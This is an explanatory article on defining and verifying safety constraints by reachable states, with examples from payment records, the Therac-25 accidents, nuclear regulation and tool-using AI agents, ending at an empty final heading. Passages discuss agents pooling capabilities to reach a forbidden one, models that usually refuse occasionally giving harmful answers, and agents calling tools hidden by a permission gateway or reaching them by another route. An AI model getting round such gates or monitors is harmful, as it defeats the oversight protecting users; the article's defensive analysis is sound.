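# Impossible and unreachable violations: defining and verifying safety constraints by the states a system can reach

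## What it means for a violation to be impossible, unreachable or unlikely

A safety constraint is a rule that a system must never be in a certain condition. For example, a lift must not move while its doors are open, and a company must not pay an invoice that nobody has approved. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport named such rules safety properties in 1977 and later described them in *The "Hoare Logic" of CSP, and All That* as properties "asserting that the program never enters an unacceptable state". Engineers now also apply the idea to access rights, vehicles, robots and, since about 2025, AI agents that act through software tools.

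A constraint may have no observed violations for one of three reasons. A violation is impossible if the system cannot represent the forbidden state. It is unreachable if the system can represent that state but nothing the system can do leads there. It is unlikely if the system can reach the state, but does it so rarely that nobody has seen it happen yet. People tend to say "that can't happen" in all three cases, but in the third it is false. The difference shows when somebody changes the system or runs it for a very long time.

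### A payment record with four states

For example, a company might keep one record for each payment request. The record holds two yes/no facts, *approved* and *paid*, and its state is the combination of their values. Both facts start at no. Two operations change the record. "Approve" sets *approved* to yes. "Pay" sets *paid* to yes, but works only if *approved* is already yes. The safety constraint is that no record may ever be in the state "paid, not approved".

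Two yes/no facts give four states:

| Approved | Paid | How a record gets there |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | every record starts here |
| yes | no | "approve" |
| yes | yes | "approve", then "pay" |
| no | yes | no sequence of the two operations ends here |

One run through the system visits the first three rows: start, approve, pay. A trace is a sequence of operations and the states it passes through, and one trace that includes a state is enough to show that the state is reachable.

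The last row is the violation state. A database can store this pair of values like any other, but no operation leads to it. "Approve" always sets approved to yes, and "pay" works only where approved is already yes and doesn't change it. A record in which approved is still no has therefore not undergone any operation, so it is still unpaid. An operation does lead out of the violation state, since "approve" would turn "paid, not approved" into "paid, approved".

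### The definitions

The general version needs five sets.

- S, the state space, contains every state that a description of the system can express, whether or not the system ever enters it.
- I, the initial states, contains the states in S from which the system may start.
- T contains the operations. Each operation amounts to a set of pairs (s, s′), meaning that it can take the system from state s to state s′. A condition such as "only if approved" simply leaves some pairs out.
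- Reach(I, T), the reachable set, contains every state at the end of some finite trace that starts in I and uses only operations in T. A trace of no steps counts, so the initial states are reachable.
- V, the violation set, contains every state in S that breaks the constraint.

A violation is *impossible* if S contains no violation state, so that V is empty. It is *unreachable* if V has members but shares none of them with the reachable set:

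V ≠ ∅ and V ∩ Reach(I, T) = ∅.

In the payment record, S has four states, I has one, the reachable set has three, and V contains only the remaining unreachable state. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, build the reachable set by combining layers: the initial states, the states one operation away, the states two operations away, and so on. For the payment record, the third layer adds "approved and paid", and later layers add no new states.

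Most systems have far more states than this, often infinitely many. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, from a course on distributed systems, uses a robot on an endless grid of whole-number points. The robot starts at (0, 5), and each move takes it one step north or one step southeast. A circle of radius 3 around the origin is a danger zone. The state space includes the points inside the circle, so the violation is not impossible, but it is unreachable. The sum of the robot's two coordinates starts at 5. A southeast move adds one to the first coordinate and subtracts one from the second, which leaves the sum unchanged, and a north move raises it. The sum therefore never falls below 5, and every point with a sum of 5 or more lies outside the circle.

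One path is enough to prove that the robot can reach a state, but proving that it can't requires ruling out every path, and there are infinitely many. The payment record has infinitely many too, because a clerk can press "approve" as often as he likes. Nobody can check them all one at a time, so a proof has to find something they have in common, like the sum of the coordinates. The section "Proving unreachability in systems that move in discrete steps" covers the usual methods for finding it, search and induction.

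### Rebuilding the record

The payment record could instead have one field, *status*, in place of the two facts, with the possible values requested, approved and paid. "Neither approved nor paid" becomes requested, "approved, not paid" becomes approved, and "approved and paid" becomes paid. "Paid, not approved" has no counterpart, so S has three members and V is empty. The violation has gone from unreachable to impossible without any change to what the company does with its payments.

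Programmers call this making illegal states unrepresentable. *Designing with types*, a tutorial on the programming language F# from F# for fun and profit, credits the phrase to Yaron Minsky. Its example is a contact list in which each contact must have an email address or a postal address. Each contact has a single field with three alternatives (email only, post only, or both) instead of two address fields and a rule about them, so the field cannot represent a contact with neither address.

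Hillel Wayne's *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* distinguishes predicative from constructive descriptions of data. A predicative description starts with a large universe of possible data and applies a test to pick out the valid part. A constructive description has rules that can generate only valid data. The two-fact record is predicative because its universe includes the illegal pair, so something else has to keep the system from reaching it. The one-field record is constructive. Oracle's Java team makes a similar point about a user record whose email field may be empty because people halfway through registration have not supplied an address yet. In that design, the rule that registered users must have an address is "implicit at best" (Inside Java, 2024).

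The rebuilt record still lets money leave the company without anyone's approval if a careless programmer adds an operation that moves a record straight from "requested" to "paid". Both values are legal, so the record never enters an illegal state. The rebuilding only made it impossible for a record to be marked as paid and not approved at the same time, and the three-valued field doesn't store whether an approval ever took place. One standard remedy is a latch, a variable that records in the present state that a past event happened. "Impossible" therefore always means impossible in a particular state space, for a particular reading of the rule.

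### What happens when the system grows

Most systems change after they are designed, for example when someone adds an import function, an administrator's override or a new way of creating records. The effect of such additions on the reachable set follows from one short result.

*If I is contained in I′, and T is contained in T′, then Reach(I, T) is contained in Reach(I′, T′).*

To prove this, take any state s in Reach(I, T). By definition, some finite trace starts in a member of I, uses only operations in T and ends in s. Its starting state also belongs to I′ and its operations all belong to T′, so the same trace exists in the larger system and s is reachable there too. *Theory Invariants*, a file in the archive of proofs for the proof checker Isabelle, contains a machine-checked version of the part about operations: if a second condition permits every action that the first permits, then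 every state reachable under the first is reachable under the second.

Adding operations or initial states can enlarge the reachable set but never shrink it, so a reachable violation stays reachable and an unreachable one may become reachable. An impossible violation stays impossible because V depends only on the state space and the constraint, not on I or T.

Adding a single operation can make the violation in the two-fact record reachable. Suppose the new operation, "restore from backup", replaces the current record with an older copy, and one backup from before the company required approvals has paid at yes and approved at no. Then a one-step trace from the starting state, using "restore from backup", ends in the violation state, even though "approve" and "pay" have not changed. The earlier proof was sound, but it relied on every operation ending with approved at yes, and the new operation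 does not.

With the one-field record, "restore from backup" cannot have this effect, because whatever it loads has to be one of the three values. The person who writes the restore function must still decide whether to reject the unapproved payment in the old backup or convert it to one of those values, and converting it to "paid" would hide the missing approval. But they have to make that decision explicitly, at the point where the function loads the old data.

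Initial states work the same way as operations. If the robot can start at (0, −4) as well as at (0, 5), one step north takes it to (0, −3), on the edge of the danger zone. Removing operations or initial states never adds reachable states, so it cannot make an unreachable violation reachable. Changing an existing operation removes some pairs (s, s′) and adds others. Relaxing the condition on "pay" counts as an addition, even though the list of operations looks the same.

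A change to the state space can make an impossible violation possible. Suppose the company later adds a field for the payment date beside the status field. A record can then have a payment date and the status "requested". This is the old violation in a new form, and it became possible without a change to any operation.

Checking each addition to a system separately is enough when the additions are initial states, but not when they are operations. Every trace starts from just one initial state, so if no violation is reachable from either of two initial states alone, none is reachable when the system allows both. A trace can, however, alternate between operations. Suppose, for this example only, that the two-fact record has a third yes/no fact, *test mode*, which starts at no. One programmer adds an operation that switches test mode on. Another adds "test pay", which sets paid to yes without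 looking for an approval, but only in test mode. If the company installs just the switch, no violation is reachable, since "pay" still needs an approval. If it installs just "test pay", that operation can never run. If it installs both, the system can reach a violation in two steps, by switching test mode on and then running "test pay".

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a result of this kind for AI agents. In the model, an agent holds a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together yield further ones. The smallest example has a single rule, which is that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together yield a forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can never reach f, but two such agents reach it at once if they pool u₁ and u₂. Spera presents the simplicity of the example as a strength, and I think that is fair, because even careful checks of each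 agent on its own would not have caught the violation.

Joint dependencies, where a step needs more than one capability at once, are also common. They appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks in which agents used several tools. Most are presumably harmless, so this figure is not the rate of violations. Based on the theorem, Spera recommends recomputing everything the agent can reach whenever someone adds a rule, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set. In the model, an agent never loses a capability it has gained, so the model does not directly fit systems whose facts can switch from yes back to no.

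### Violations that are merely unlikely

A violation is merely unlikely if V does share a state with the reachable set, but the traces that end there have a low probability. Change the payment system once more, for this example only. The company drops the fixed condition on "pay" and has a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, read the file and judge whether anyone approved the payment. Suppose that the model wrongly lets an unapproved payment through once in a thousand times, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it handles 1,000 unapproved requests without a mistake is

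0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So there is a 63% chance of at least one violation. After 5,000 such requests, the chance of no violations is below 1%. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used the same formula for programs. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about pᴺ, so p has to be extremely close to 1 when N is large. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, apply this reasoning to language models and remark that an error rate of one in a thousand "seems low" but makes failure inevitable on a task with thousands of dependent steps.

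Real steps are seldom independent, so the 37% should not be read as a forecast. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long chains of calls to software services, the model gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. The formula would then give about 35% for a chain of 20, but the model passed 72.7% of those chains, and even the low end of the 90% interval is 45.5%. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by contrast, the average accuracy of each step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, so a constant error rate would have been too optimistic. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that recovers from an error can still succeed, and dependence between steps can make the chance of a flawless run higher or lower than pᴺ. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an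 empirically confirmed law".

None of this turns an unlikely violation into an unreachable one, and neither does a great deal of effort spent on lowering the error rate. Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without one mistake. Their system samples several answers for each move and accepts an answer once it leads every rival by k votes. In their simplified analysis, with one wrong answer competing against the right one, the chance of accepting the right one is

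1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where p is the chance that a single sample is right. With p at 0.99 and a lead of three votes, a million-move run would succeed about a third of the time; with a lead of four, about 99% of the time. That is a remarkable return on one extra vote. Still, the formula gives exactly 1 for no finite k unless p is already 1, and the wrong move remains available at every step.

The probability of a violation also depends on who chooses the operations. If restoring an old backup causes a violation and staff restore it once in ten years, the violation is rare, but an attacker who knows about the backup can restore it deliberately. An unreachable violation stays unreachable even when an attacker chooses the operations, provided the attacker can use only the listed ones.

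### What clean tests establish

Suppose a tester runs a system 1,000 times and sees no violation. By the arithmetic above, this would happen 37% of the time if the true violation rate were 0.1% per run, and about 5% of the time if it were 0.3%. The tester therefore has fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but almost none to distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero.

That gap is large for widely used systems. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the deployed model handles billions a day. They also found that queries a model nearly always refuses can have a small but non-zero chance of producing a harmful answer. If query i has the chance pᵢ, the risk of at least one harmful answer over n queries is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which rises as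 n grows. Their method estimates these chances on a small sample and extrapolates from the highest of them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That is useful knowledge about frequency, but it assumes that the test queries resemble the queries in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare failures. The payment record has the same problem, because a million clean runs of "approve" and "pay" contain no information about "restore from backup".

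Dijkstra's notes are also the source of the best-known sentence on the subject, that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". Dijkstra gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. One could in principle try all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, but at some tens of microseconds each, that would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that establishing the circuit's correctness requires reasoning from its internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) likewise recalls concluding in the 1970s that proof was the only way to be sure that programs whose parts run at the same time were correct, because their operations can interleave in so many orders.

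*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the famous sentence is a little too strong, because tests do show absence if they cover every possible input. Tests can also complete a proof. If the inputs are divided into classes, and it is proved that all members of a class work if one does, then testing one member of each class is enough. The two-fact payment record is small enough to test completely. There are six cases, since each of the two operations can be tried in each of the three states other than the violation state, and none of them ends in "paid, not approved". Every trace, however long, consists of steps from among those six, so these tests amount to a proof, provided that the outcome of an operation depends on nothing outside the record.

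A proof can also miss violations, because it shows only that a system conforms to a specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Tests run on the real system, with whatever operations it has, so they can find some of the violations a proof misses. For example, a tester who happens to restore an old backup can find a violation that a proof covering only "approve" and "pay" would not.

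## Choosing whether to remove the violation state or block the way to it

A designer who learns that "restore from backup" can load an unapproved payment can respond in five ways, which the table lists from the strongest guarantee to the weakest. The example is the payment record with two facts, *approved* and *paid*, and three operations: "approve", "pay" and "restore from backup".

| Option | What the company does | "Paid, not approved" is then |
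|---|---|---|
| Make the state inexpressible | Replaces the two facts with one status field | impossible |
| Withhold the capability | Removes "restore from backup" | unreachable |
| Guard the operation | Makes "restore from backup" refuse any copy that is paid and not approved | unreachable, as long as the check works |
| Detect and undo | Searches for such records every night and recovers the money | reachable, but brief |
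| Accept a bounded probability | Keeps the operation and estimates how often it will do harm | reachable, but rare |

The stronger options usually take more away from the people who use the system, so the top row is not always the right choice.

### Making the state inexpressible

The single status field makes an illegal state unrepresentable, a practice programmers apply to many other kinds of data. Hillel Wayne's *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* gives the example of a program that stores a set of friends and a set of enemies, and must keep checking that nobody is in both. If the program instead stores one table that gives each person a single entry, "friend" or "enemy", nobody can be both. Similarly, a program that must never put two objects in the same place can store the occupant of each place instead of the place of each object.

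Once the structure makes a violation impossible, nobody has to remember to check for it. But Wayne notes that a structure built to fit one set of rules exactly tends to work badly when the rules change, and that the trick with places becomes much harder once each object covers an area.

The practice also works better inside one component than across several. *Scaling "Make Illegal States Unrepresentable"* (2017) points out that the valid states of two components together are generally only some of the combinations of their separately valid states. Suppose the company's bank keeps its own ledger. "Requested" is a legal status in the payment record and "money sent" is a legal entry in the ledger, but together they are a violation, and the company cannot redesign the bank's ledger to exclude that combination.

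Other programmers object on behalf of users. *Don't throw away invalid data* describes how programs repeatedly reject and discard input from people who use them in legitimate ways that the designers did not foresee. Sean Goedecke argues in *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful* (2025) that code should be more flexible than the picture of the business behind it, because someone will eventually have to break the constraints.

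Wayne has since put the objection more precisely. In *Illegal vs Unwanted States* (2026), from the newsletter Computer Things, he calls a state illegal if the system should never be in it, and unwanted if the system should not stay in it. Many states that engineers would like to treat as illegal are only unwanted. A calendar could make double-booking impossible, but some people do it on purpose and decide later. Airlines could make overbooking impossible, but they expect some passengers not to turn up, and they only need to ensure by boarding that there are no more passengers than seats. Other unwanted states, such as a broken network connection, come from outside the system, which cannot detect or repair them unless it can represent them.

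The payment rule could turn out to be of this kind. Suppose, for this paragraph, that the company sometimes pays a locksmith at night and gets the approval in the morning. "Paid, not approved" is then an unwanted state. With the single status field, the night clerk could only leave the payment out of the records or enter an approval that nobody gave. Both are worse than accurately recording the unwanted state. The company would do better to record payment and approval separately and require an approval within, say, 24 hours.

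Removing the violation state suits cases where nobody ever has a reason to be in that state, the rule seldom changes, and one team controls the data.

### Withholding the capability

A system can also keep the violation state expressible but lack any operation that produces it. If nobody can run "restore from backup", the unapproved payment stays in the archive. Unlike a check, this approach doesn't depend on anything working correctly at the dangerous moment. However, the designer has to know every remaining operation and what they can do in combination, since two operations that are harmless separately can together produce the violation. The system also loses the legitimate uses of the missing operation, so in this example the company could not recover lost data from its backups.

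Deny-by-default permissions apply this option to every action, because nobody can do anything until an administrator permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes such a system for AI agents, in which a gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no policy permits. The main benefit is that if an administrator forgets to permit a tool, the agent cannot do part of its job and somebody complains. If everything is allowed by default, a tool the administrator forgot to block stays available, and people may notice only after the agent has misused it.

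The gateway also removes any tool it would always refuse from the list the agent sees. A language model can still guess a tool's name, so AWS's claim that an agent can't attempt to use a tool it doesn't know exists is slightly too strong, but the gateway would refuse the call anyway. The protection covers only calls that go through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the same tool can still use it.

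Programming languages can withhold operations in the same way. *Rust Patterns That Matter #18* gives the example of a network connection that may send data only when connected. In the obvious version, every function that depends on the connection's state has to check it, and forgetting one check causes a bug. In the typestate pattern, disconnected and connected connections have different types, and only the connected type has a "send" function, so code that calls "send" before connecting does not compile.

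Withholding an operation is the natural choice when the user or agent doesn't need it. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions can do its job without being able to pay invoices.

### Guarding the operation

People often need an operation that is dangerous only in some circumstances. The designer can then put a gate in front of it, a component that checks each proposed operation and can refuse it. The "pay" operation has had a gate from the start, since it works only on approved records. A gate leaves the system more useful than a ban does, but it must run every time, apply the right rule and have accurate information.

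Two examples from AWS show how the last two can go wrong. In the first, a policy allows bulk discounts only to customers in the top tier who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own request. The gate can therefore ensure that the request is for at least 50 items, but not that the customer wants 50. An edit can also loosen a policy by accident. In the second example, a policy blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition that limits the block to orders above 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. An AWS tool compares the two versions mathematically and reports that the new one is more permissive.

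### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a gate that failed is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of the patients died of the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

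The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The violation state was a full-strength beam without the target and filter in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which are hardware gates. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and gave many of their functions to software.

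At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not detect edits. One part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and nothing in the software appears to have compared the two. The patient should have received 180 rads, then the unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. Three weeks later the same sequence injured a second patient, and both patients died.

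The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The software stored a number that was supposed to be zero only when the turntable needed no further check. During setup the program repeatedly added one to this number, which was stored in a single byte and so could not exceed 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at one of these moments, while the turntable was in a position meant for a lamp, and the beam came on. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

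The older Therac-20 also contained the error behind the fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same error. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance in Chicago.

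AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was to have clinics disable the cursor-up key by removing its cap and taping over the contacts, so an operator who made a mistake had to enter the whole prescription again. This blocked one path to the violation state, but the path at Yakima did not involve that key. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each error as it was found did not make the machine safe. AECL eventually added a hardware interlock for the turntable and a separate sensor for its position. A consultant had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses came to light.

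Gates also lose their value when they stop people too often. The Therac-25 halted so often for harmless reasons that one therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. For many faults, the operator could press "P" to proceed. The operator at Tyler did this after the first overdose because such stops had never caused anything worse than a delay.

A gate is right for an operation that people need and that is safe under conditions the gate can observe. If a failure could kill somebody, the example of the Therac-20 suggests adding a second gate that does not share the first one's software. That separation has become harder to find. Leveson remarks in a later retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

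### Detecting and undoing

The next option lets the system enter the violation state and then gets it out. This restricts users the least, because it blocks no actions in advance, but it depends on detecting the violation in time and being able to reverse it. A wrong entry in a record is easy to correct, while a payment to a fraudster may be gone before the nightly search runs.

The Therac-25 also had detection. Its original software shut off the beam after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds, and the overdoses happened within that time. AECL later changed this to a single high reading and added a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one strong pulse. Radiation can't be removed from a patient once delivered, so detection could only limit the harm. The readings could also be misleading, as after the first Tyler overdose, when the display showed 6 units delivered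 out of 202, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it.

Detecting and undoing is the right choice for unwanted states, and for violations that staff can reverse completely before anyone suffers from them.

### Accepting a small probability, and how nuclear regulation limits it

When the other options are unavailable or have too many drawbacks, the designer may accept that the violation can happen but argue that it will be very rare. Users lose no functionality, but the argument is only as reliable as the estimate of the violation's probability. The section "Bounding the risk when the transitions are known only from data" covers ways to calculate that estimate.

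AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. It left out programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. After an overdose in Ontario, AECL changed some switches and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although it did not know for certain what had caused the accident. The physicist at Yakima later cited this figure as a reason the staff had not believed that their first injured patient had received an overdose.

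Nuclear regulators have tried to specify what such an argument must contain. Since the early 1990s they have used the term "practical elimination" for accidents that a plant's design must rule out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its current guidance in SSG-88, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024). The term applies only to sequences of events that could release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it too early for measures outside the plant to protect people, and that no reasonably practicable means could mitigate. The IAEA accepts a demonstration that the sequence is either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high level of confidence". It prefers physical impossibility wherever designers can show it.

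To show that a sequence is physically impossible, designers must demonstrate that the laws of nature and the reactor's inherent characteristics prevent it. They may not rely on active components or operator actions, so the IAEA expects the argument to work only in very specific cases. One example is a reactor core whose physics suppresses any rise in power under every possible combination of conditions.

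In the terms used here, such an accident is unreachable rather than impossible, since engineers can describe it. The claim is so strong because it rests on the laws of nature, which nobody can add to, instead of on a list of operations. A gate with moving parts cannot support such a claim, however reliable it is.

To establish that a sequence is extremely unlikely, designers must show that the safety measures are adequate and independent of each other, with margins to spare. They must also test how far the result depends on uncertain assumptions, and justify any probability model they use. If the plant has a target frequency for releases, the combined frequency of all the sequences must stay below it. Essential operator actions should be few, and designers must examine whether staff would have the information, working conditions and time to carry them out. Where a single part must not break,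 such as the reactor vessel, designers need evidence of its quality from design and manufacture through to inspections during operation. Meeting a numerical target is not enough by itself, so AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ would not have been sufficient on its own.

The evidence needed to rule out an accident can depend on the reactor's design. A core that melts under high pressure can spray molten material into the containment building and overheat the building. In a pressurized heavy water reactor, the tubes that hold the pressure would fail from the heat before much of the core melted, so the IAEA counts this accident as physically impossible. In a reactor with a single pressure vessel, a release system has to relieve the pressure in time. Designers must show by analysis that the system would work, and estimate how reliable the system and its operators would be. The IAEA requires emergency plans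 even after a successful demonstration of either kind.

### A procedure for choosing

A designer can choose among the five options in four steps.

1. Find out whether anyone has a good reason to be in the state. If so, keep it expressible, set a time limit for leaving it, and apply the remaining steps to the harm it could lead to. For an airline, that means passengers without seats, not overbooking.
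2. Find out whether staff can reverse the violation completely before it hurts anyone. If they can, detecting and undoing it is usually enough.
3. If they can't, consider how bad the violation would be. For a small loss, a single gate with a measured failure rate will do. For a death or a ruinous loss, start at the top of the table and move down only when an option is unavailable. If that leads to a gate, add a second, independent one. If it leads to a probability, ask for the kinds of evidence the IAEA asks for.
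4. Consider what changes most often. If people keep adding operations, prefer an inexpressible state or deny-by-default permissions, because neither depends on somebody recognising the danger in each addition. If the rule itself keeps changing, keep the data flexible and put the rule in one gate, where people can edit it and compare the versions.

For the payment system, the procedure favours the single status field if nobody needs to pay before approval, the company often cannot get its money back, and programmers add operations every few months while the rule stays the same. The field still permits a jump from "requested" straight to "paid", so the company also needs the gate on "pay" and should block every new operation from setting the status to "paid" until somebody has reviewed that operation.

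## Describing the violation as a set of states

The payment example has so far taken the violation state, "paid, not approved", as given. In practice, people start from a harm, such as money lost to a forged invoice, and have to turn it into a condition a computer can evaluate. An error at this step is easy to miss because the proof that follows can be correct but cover the wrong set of states.

### From a loss to a condition

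Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for working out how a system could cause harm. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) begin with losses, such as deaths, damaged vehicles or leaked information, and then look for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough.

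The handbook separates hazards from losses because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. Whether a leak at a nuclear plant kills anyone depends on the wind and on where the nearest city is, and the plant's engineers can't control the wind. They can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

For the payment system, the loss is money paid to somebody the company doesn't owe. Several plausible descriptions of the hazard fail the handbook's tests. "A criminal sends a forged invoice" describes something outside the system. "The clerk is distracted" is a cause, and an analysis that starts from particular causes tends to overlook others. "Money leaves the company's account" can lead to a loss, but the system exists to pay people; the handbook's equivalent is "aircraft in flight". "The company makes an unsafe payment" is circular, since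 the hazard is supposed to define "unsafe".

"The company pays a request that nobody has approved" qualifies as a hazard. Many unapproved invoices are genuine, so paying one won't always cause a loss, but in the worst case the invoice is forged. The handbook inverts the hazard to get the safety constraint, "The company must not pay a request that nobody has approved."

To use that English description in a proof, we have to restate it as a condition on variables that the system records. The payment record has two, *approved* and *paid*, so the obvious condition is "*paid* is yes and *approved* is no". That condition worked in the earlier sections because no operation could take an approval away.

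### Revoking an approval

This example adds one operation to the two-fact record: "revoke approval", which a manager can use at any time to set *approved* back to no. "Approve" and "pay" work as before, and "restore from backup" is not included.

The trace approve, pay, revoke ends in "paid, not approved" without breaking the rule. A manager approved the request, the company paid it, and the manager later withdrew the approval, perhaps because the goods were faulty. The rule requires an approval to be in force at the moment of payment, but the condition tests only whether the request is paid and unapproved in the current state.

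No condition on the same two facts can distinguish a payment whose approval was later revoked from one that was never approved, because both leave the record in the same state. The company could make that state unreachable again by forbidding revocation after payment, but it would then be changing how it does business just to make the condition work.

Checking the condition against only the current records can also miss real violations. Suppose a faulty version of "pay" lets an unapproved payment through, and a manager presses "approve" the next morning. A search that night finds a record that is paid and approved.

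The record does not store whether the event has happened. We can add a third yes/no fact, *unapproved payment*, which starts at no. Any operation that turns *paid* from no to yes while *approved* is no also turns *unapproved payment* to yes. No operation ever turns it back, which makes it a latch. The violation set V now contains every state in which the latch is at yes, whatever the other two facts are.

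Three yes/no facts give eight states:

| Approved | Paid | Unapproved payment | How a record gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | every record starts here |
| yes | no | no | "approve" |
| yes | yes | no | "approve", then "pay" |
| no | yes | no | "approve", "pay", then "revoke approval" |
| either | either | yes | no sequence of the three operations ends in any of these four states |

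Only "pay" could set the latch to yes, and "pay" can happen only when *approved* is yes, so the latch stays at no in every trace. Four states are reachable, and none is in V. "Paid, not approved" is now outside V as long as the latch is at no.

A latch that never moves in the current system becomes important once somebody changes that system. If a programmer removes the condition on "pay", the system can enter V in one step from the start, and neither a later approval nor a revocation takes it out again. In the record with a single status field, a latch would catch the jump from "requested" to "paid", because it would turn to yes whenever the status changed to "paid" from anything other than "approved".

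The latch doesn't affect what the operations do to the other facts, so for a proof it doesn't have to exist outside the formal model, the mathematical description that the proof is about. If the company also wants to find violations in the running system, it has to store the latch where operations such as restoring a backup can't overwrite it.

### Violations that show after finitely many steps

The latch works because nothing that happens later can change the fact that an unapproved payment took place. Safety properties in general have this feature. Lamport first described them informally in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), where such a property "states that something will not happen". Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published a precise definition in 1985, which *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) expresses in terms of bad prefixes.

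This section treats the system as running forever, so a complete trace is infinite. A finite trace is a *bad prefix* for a property if every infinite trace that begins with it breaks the property. The property is a *safety property* if every infinite trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi's example is the rule that every message received was previously sent. If a message arrives that nobody has sent, the trace up to that point is a bad prefix, because sending the message later doesn't undo the violation.

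In a payment system where the "pay" action no longer has a condition, the one-step trace "pay" is a bad prefix, but "approve, pay, revoke" is not, because many harmless traces begin with it.

Latches are so widely useful because safety properties can equivalently be defined as those of the form "at every moment, such-and-such is true of the past". The payment rule becomes "at every moment, if a payment takes place, somebody has approved it and nobody has revoked the approval since". The variables only have to store as much of the past as that statement mentions.

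The general tool for storing it is a monitor automaton. This is a small machine with finitely many states, one of them an alarm, that changes state in step with the system. Unlike a gate, it never refuses anything. A monitor for the payment rule needs three states:

- "No approval in force" is the starting state. "Approve" moves the monitor to "approval in force", and "pay" moves it to "alarm".
- In "approval in force", "revoke approval" moves it back, and "pay" leaves it where it is.
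- In "alarm", it stays forever.

When the monitor is combined with the system, each state is a pair made up of a record state and a monitor state, and each operation updates both. V contains every pair in which the monitor is in "alarm", and the system obeys the rule if and only if no such pair is reachable. The original two-fact record has four states and the monitor has three, so there are 12 pairs. The three operations can reach four of them, none with the monitor in "alarm". Because the rule about history is now expressed in terms of reachable states, the methods in "Proving unreachability in systems that move in discrete steps" apply unchanged.

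Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Kupferman and Vardi prove that a monitor that recognises every bad prefix of an LTL safety property can be doubly exponential in size relative to the length of the formula. They therefore use a weaker monitor that recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. For the kinds of safety formula people normally write, this monitor is no harder to build than the automaton that general-purpose verification tools already use.

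The monitor that needs less computation may raise its alarm a step or more after the violation. This delay doesn't affect a proof, which covers all the continuations, but it is a problem for a gate, which has to act before the operation runs. "Keeping a tool-using AI agent out of violation states" discusses which safety properties a gate can enforce.

### Rules with no violation state

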